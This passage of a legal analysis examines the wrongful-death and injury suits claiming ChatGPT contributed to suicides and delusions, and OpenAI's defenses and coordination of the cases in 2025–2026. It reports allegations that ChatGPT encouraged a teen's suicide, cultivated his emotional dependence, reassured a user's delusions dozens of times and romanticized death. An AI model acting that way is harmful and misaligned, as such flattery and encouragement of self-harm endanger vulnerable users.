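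The rule about minors is also a weak defense because California generally lets a minor cancel a contract, and lets the heirs or personal representative do so if the minor dies. The Raines may therefore be able to set aside the terms altogether. OpenAI could also foresee teenage users, because its terms allowed them with a parent's permission.

Misuse could still reduce the damages the family recovers. Under the notes in Justia's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2009), a jury may count even foreseeable misuse toward the plaintiff's share of fault if it was a substantial factor in the harm. If a jury set the damages at $10 million and put 20 percent of the fault on Adam, OpenAI would owe $8 million. The misuse argument seems more likely to reduce the damages in this way than to win OpenAI the case.

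### The warning not to rely on ChatGPT

OpenAI also cited a clause in its terms against relying on ChatGPT's output as the only source of truth or factual information, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*. The clause has little to do with the Raines' allegations. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and gave him information that was accurate enough to be dangerous, not that he believed a false fact.

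Edelson's reply about ChatGPT being "programmed to act" in a certain way applies here too. The amended complaint quotes ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother knew only "the version of you you let him see", whereas it had "seen it all" and was "still your friend". OpenAI would be relying on general small print even though ChatGPT's messages encouraged trust in conversation after conversation.

California courts have also long limited sellers' ability to avoid liability by contract. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the state's Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not escape strict liability through the limits in its sales contract. OpenAI's clause might count for more as a warning, which would help the company against the failure to warn claim. But the clause warns about factual errors. It doesn't mention that long conversations can weaken the safeguards or that a user might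 become dependent on the product, which are much closer to the dangers the families allege.

### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot

In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI invoked Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. The law is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. If the defense succeeded, it could end much of the case without a trial.

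The difficulty is that ChatGPT wrote the replies. The statute protects a service only from liability for information provided by "another information content provider", meaning anyone else responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. OpenAI could argue that the model draws on text by millions of other people and that users steer it with their prompts. A search engine keeps its protection when it displays an extract from someone else's page, but that extract has an identifiable outside author, and the sentences ChatGPT wrote to Adam about his own family have none.

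At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not cover AI-generated text. His remark shows that resistance to OpenAI's reading extends beyond plaintiffs' lawyers, though it was not a ruling.

The family can also argue that they are suing over ChatGPT's design, regardless of who supplied the words. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot app could count as a product under product liability law (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Her decision came before any trial and does not bind a California court, but it gave the Raines a recent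 example to cite.

The design argument covers memory and flattery, which are features of the product, but the family also relies heavily on particular sentences. OpenAI can argue that a claim about those sentences is a claim about content, so the plaintiffs still need the argument about who wrote them.

### Later safety changes as evidence

Besides the parental controls and the October 2025 update, OpenAI added Trusted Contact in May 2026. This optional feature lets an adult name someone OpenAI may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. Plaintiffs would want to ask a jury why OpenAI had not taken these steps earlier.

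Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using later precautions to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix a danger for fear of seeming to admit fault. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply that section to strict liability. The plaintiff blamed an accident on an aluminum gearbox, and the court upheld the use of evidence that the manufacturer had later switched to iron. It reasoned that a mass producer would be unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one piece of evidence from a jury.

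The Raines and the seven plaintiffs plead both negligence and strict liability. A judge could therefore admit evidence of the later changes on the strict liability claims and tell jurors to ignore it on negligence, though jurors would find that hard to do. Trusted Contact would be especially useful to the Shamblins, who want OpenAI to alert users' emergency contacts, because it suggests that a similar feature was feasible. OpenAI could answer that an optional feature in 2026 is weak evidence of what it could have built well in 2024.

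Section 1151 doesn't cover the changes to the model's instructions in May 2024 and February 2025, because OpenAI made them before Adam died.

### The same defenses in the seven suits

OpenAI made these arguments about Adam Raine. In November 2025, the company had not said how they would fare against the seven plaintiffs, so any judgment about that is analysis.

| Defense | Best fit among the seven suits | Poor fit |
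|---|---|---|
| Minors need a parent's permission | Lacey, who was 17 | The other six, who were adults |
| No use for suicide or self-harm | Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking | Brooks, Madden, Irwin |
| No bypassing of safeguards | Lacey, who gave an innocent reason for a question | Enneking, who stated his plan openly |
| No reliance on output alone | Brooks, Madden, Irwin | Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking |
| Earlier mental health problems | Shamblin, Enneking | Brooks, who reports none |
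| Section 230 | Much the same in all seven | None in particular |

Amaurie Lacey's case is the most similar to Raine, and OpenAI could reuse nearly all of its Raine answer there. In the three cases brought by survivors, it would need a new defense, because the rule in *Tate* does not apply where nobody died, and Brooks, Madden and Irwin did not ask ChatGPT for help with self-harm. In Brooks's complaint, Tech Justice Law Project says he began using ChatGPT in 2023 for ordinary work tasks such as drafting emails.

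The reliance clause is weak in the Raine case but more useful against these three plaintiffs, who say they acted on what ChatGPT told them. OpenAI could argue that Brooks should have checked his theory with somebody else sooner. But a jury may give little weight to a warning in the terms when ChatGPT reassured him more than 50 times.

Ceccanti falls between the two groups. He died by suicide, but his wife's claim centers on delusions, so the self-harm rule covers little of his alleged use. OpenAI's best argument is that he had stopped using ChatGPT before he died, so his wife would have to show that its effects lasted after he stopped.

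California law may not govern every question. The Raines lived in California, but the seven suits concern people from six other states and Ontario. If a judge applied the law of the plaintiff's home state or province, the tests for misuse, for a minor's contract and for whether suicide breaks the chain of causation could differ from case to case.

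## The coordinated case and OpenAI's statements in 2026

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge brought the seven suits, the Raine case and four others together in one proceeding, a step OpenAI had supported. By December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, but OpenAI's known legal arguments still came mostly from other ChatGPT cases. Its public statements about the deaths hardly changed, though it had new safety features to cite.

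### How the cases came together

On November 14, 2025, eight days after they sued, the seven plaintiffs petitioned for a coordinated proceeding, which California uses to put similar cases from different counties before one judge. They asked for the Raine case to be included. Four of the eight cases were in Los Angeles and four in San Francisco.

OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams. Adams was an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. The same law firm filed both opponents' suits (Edelson PC, 2026).

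Judge Stephen Murphy heard the petition on January 30, 2026, and granted it on February 3. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists twelve cases, including all seven suits. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) had reported thirteen after the hearing. The extra case may be Taylor Rose Knowlton's, which Murphy left out because he saw no sign that the plaintiffs' lawyers had given proper notice of it.

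Murphy paused every case until a trial judge could take over. During the pause, neither side could file motions about discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) or pursue any challenge to a complaint, though the lawyers still had to try to settle existing disputes over evidence among themselves. OpenAI had filed its own motion for a pause, with a hearing set for February 19. Murphy took it off the calendar because his order had already paused the cases.

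### What each side gains and loses

Coordination mainly saves the plaintiffs work. In the memorandum supporting their petition, filed with the Superior Court of California, their lawyers estimated that the eight original cases would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Questioning the same 20 employees separately in each case could mean 160 sessions. The lawyers also argued that companies facing mass litigation almost always settle only after courts have combined the cases.

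To win coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers played down the differences between their clients. They told the court that apart from the victims' ages, the deaths and a few extra claims, there were no "appreciable differences" among the eight cases, because all involved the same version of the same product. That fairly describes the evidence about GPT-4o's design, but not the evidence about cause. The judge can still consider differences in cause if the cases are coordinated. The plaintiffs relied on *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court*, a 1992 appeal over about 600 breast implant suits, in which the court said that coordinated cases need not be tried together and that the judge can separate out unusual ones.

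OpenAI makes the same savings. It also has one judge, instead of a dozen who might each rule against it, deciding questions that California's appeals courts have barely addressed. A pause usually helps a defendant, too. But a bad ruling would now hurt the company in every case, and a damaging document found for one plaintiff would be available to all of them.

The Raines opposed coordination and had the most to lose from it. Murphy's order does not include their reasons, but an obvious one is that their case was ahead of the others and might have to wait for them. When the seven plaintiffs petitioned for coordination, they wrote that OpenAI had answered none of the eight complaints and that discovery had not begun. This was soon out of date for the Raine case, where OpenAI filed its answer on November 25 and had already been asking the family for evidence.

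### Before Judge Schulman

The trial judge is Ethan P. Schulman, also of San Francisco Superior Court. At a hearing on July 24, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits, then about two dozen, could soon reach 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Swift wrote that the litigation could last for years. Microsoft is a defendant in some of the other cases but was not named in the seven lawsuits' original complaints.

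Schulman then approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four co-lead lawyers, one liaison and a steering committee of six. He warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" or he would reorganize the team, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported on August 4. One of the co-lead lawyers is Rachel Lanier, whose firm helped file the Shamblin suit. Because the cases are coordinated, lawyers the seven plaintiffs did not choose may now make decisions that affect their cases.

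No answer or demurrer by OpenAI in any of the seven suits has turned up in published orders or news coverage up to early December 2026, and neither has a ruling on the plaintiffs' claims or a trial date. A demurrer is a motion arguing that a complaint fails in law even if its facts are true. OpenAI may still have filed something, since reporters don't cover every filing, and the lack of coverage doesn't show what the company would argue. The plaintiffs expected a demurrer on the same grounds in every case, probably including the First Amendment.

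One argument has surfaced from the coordinated cases, but only secondhand. OpenAI has argued "in court filings" that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local news report of December 1 that also gives the count of 33 suits. The report does not identify the filings, so they may not come from any of the seven lawsuits.

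The distinction matters because strict liability applies to products. If Schulman decided that ChatGPT was a service, the plaintiffs would lose their strict liability claims. They could continue with their negligence claims, but they would have to prove carelessness. They would also lose the benefit of the *Ault* decision, and with it their main route to telling a jury about OpenAI's later safety features.

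The plaintiffs answer that they are suing over design choices. Matthew Bergman, whose firm helped bring the seven suits, told reporters that these were "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The plaintiffs can also cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 Florida ruling on treating chatbots as products.

### What OpenAI has argued in other ChatGPT cases

OpenAI's filings in other cases are evidence of its wider strategy, not of its position in the seven suits. In the Lyons case, it tried to extend the advantages of coordination. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in San Francisco on December 29, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and his mother's death. On March 10, 2026, five weeks after Murphy's order, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case. It argued that the suit would waste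 the court's resources and duplicate the state proceeding, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026).

Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13 to halt the federal suit. Under the Colorado River doctrine, federal courts may step aside for a very similar state case only in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state cases would settle everything in the federal one, because First County Bank is suing over the killing of Adams and Lyons is suing over Soelberg's suicide. He also wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that he had to defer, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

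Part of Seeborg's reasoning could still matter to the seven suits. He pointed out that, for a failure to warn claim, the risk of a user attacking someone else may not be the same as the risk of self-harm, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. OpenAI could similarly argue that the risk of delusion is different from the risk of self-harm. It had written rules about suicide by 2022, but in early 2025 its investigators were not yet looking for psychological distress, so Brooks, Madden and Irwin may find it harder than the bereaved families to show what the company actually knew. They would then have to rely on what it should have known, and OpenAI would have weak grounds to object to that standard because it had not been looking for the danger.

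In Florida, OpenAI faces a federal suit by the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

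This argument would be weaker in most of the seven suits because the people hurt were ChatGPT's own users. Makers have long had a legal duty to warn users of a product's dangers, but the law has been much slower to require anyone to warn strangers or the police about a third person. OpenAI could best use the argument against Joshua Enneking's mother, who complains partly that nobody at the company raised an alarm. But if her account is accurate, her son typed out his plan, so OpenAI would find it hard to say it had no way of knowing.

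It is even harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance in the cases over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI's systems flagged the killer's account eight months before the shooting, and that company leaders overruled a safety team that wanted to tell the police. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert them, and Altman apologized publicly, according to Edelson PC, which represents the families. The acknowledgment and apology went well beyond anything the company had told the press about the seven suits in November.

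### The free speech defense

The Florida widow has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In outline, the free speech defense treats a chatbot's replies as speech that people have a right to receive, even when a machine composes it. On this view, a large jury award would punish that speech and make companies censor their models.

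Character.AI's lawyers made this argument in *Garcia*, a mother's suit over her son's death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and she let the case go on, according to the Daily Journal. Plaintiffs in other cases have an interest in quoting her, but she only declined to decide the question in the defendants' favor at an early stage. Another judge with a fuller record could still conclude that a chatbot's words are speech.

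The speech defense has some merit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes the view that people should be free to create works without fearing liability for what "a tiny fraction of the audience" does. The publisher of a sad novel does not owe damages to a reader who despairs, but that novel is the same for every reader. ChatGPT wrote its replies for one person who had just described his state of mind. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, said in the same article that even if the output is speech, the Constitution does not automatically protect it, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. The four bereaved families in the seven suits rely on California's law against assisting suicide.

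The free speech defense is also in some tension with the Section 230 defense OpenAI raised in the Raine case. To win under Section 230, OpenAI has to argue that someone else supplied the words, while a free speech defense applies most naturally when the words are the company's own. Defendants may plead inconsistent defenses, and OpenAI can reduce the conflict by relying on the rights of users who want to read the replies, but a judge who hears both defenses will probably ask whether the replies were OpenAI's speech or someone else's.

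### "Reserve judgment"

OpenAI's main public statement on the litigation in 2026 was *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 27). The company wrote that the court had coordinated the cases and that plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. It restated the principles it had published with its answer in the Raine case and asked readers to "reserve judgment", saying the cases were complex and involved circumstances "often not reflected in the initial filings".

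That caution is generally reasonable, since the complaints quote only what the plaintiffs' lawyers chose. But OpenAI had not held back in the Raine case, where it had argued three months earlier that the full chat history showed ChatGPT was not the cause. The court process that readers were supposed to wait for was also on hold, because Murphy's pause was still in force. OpenAI had itself sought a pause.

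The post ended much as the company's statement on the seven suits had begun, with sympathy for people in "incredibly heartbreaking situations". It then repeated the sentence about training ChatGPT to recognize distress. Careful lawyers are probably responsible for the repetition. It keeps OpenAI from saying anything about one plaintiff that another could use, but the families learned nothing from it about their own cases.

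OpenAI took a different tone in October 2026, when the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued it on the same day. The states allege that ChatGPT has coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. But their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The company replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

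That reply carries a risk that the sympathetic statements did not. In a consumer protection case, a company's public statements about safety are part of the evidence, and "industry-leading" is a claim about safety. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the phrase is the kind of vague boast courts often excuse, but that would be harder if a state showed that a specific feature, such as parental alerts, did not work as described.

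### The new safety features

OpenAI promised its Trusted Contact feature in the February post and added it in May. The feature is similar to the alerts that Shamblin's parents want a court to order, but it is optional, and users have to choose a contact in advance, while they are well enough to want one. The complaints describe people who were drifting away from their families, and someone in that state may never turn it on. OpenAI did not say in February how many distressed users it expected the feature to reach.

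OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, ten days after Murphy's order. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that it had used their feedback to improve newer models. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1 percent could be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI did not say that it was withdrawing the model because it was dangerous. The withdrawal does not affect the plaintiffs' claims for past injuries, but it makes a court order covering only GPT-4o less useful. The Shamblins and Brooks will therefore need to persuade a judge that the changes they want should apply to its successors.

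In August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. It is the company's best answer to the states, but it has little to do with most of the seven suits, because Amaurie Lacey was the only user among them under 18. The outside evidence so far is discouraging, since the Youth AI Safety Institute still found many missed crisis referrals in its October tests.

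OpenAI also answered the states with figures on ordinary use. It repeated its average of under 15 minutes a day and said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Neither figure rules out a small group who use it for hours, or who use it for homework and also confide in it.

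Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. His father sued on October 14, and the case is now one of the 33 in the coordinated proceeding, according to The San Francisco Focal. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized death, and kept the conversation going after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father said the chatbot had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

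Mathias died six months after the October 2025 update that OpenAI had cited in reply to the seven suits, and two months after it withdrew GPT-4o. His family's allegations are one side of the case, but if they are accurate, OpenAI can't blame the problem on an old model. He died before OpenAI introduced the trusted contact feature or ChatGPT for Teens, so his case doesn't show whether either works.
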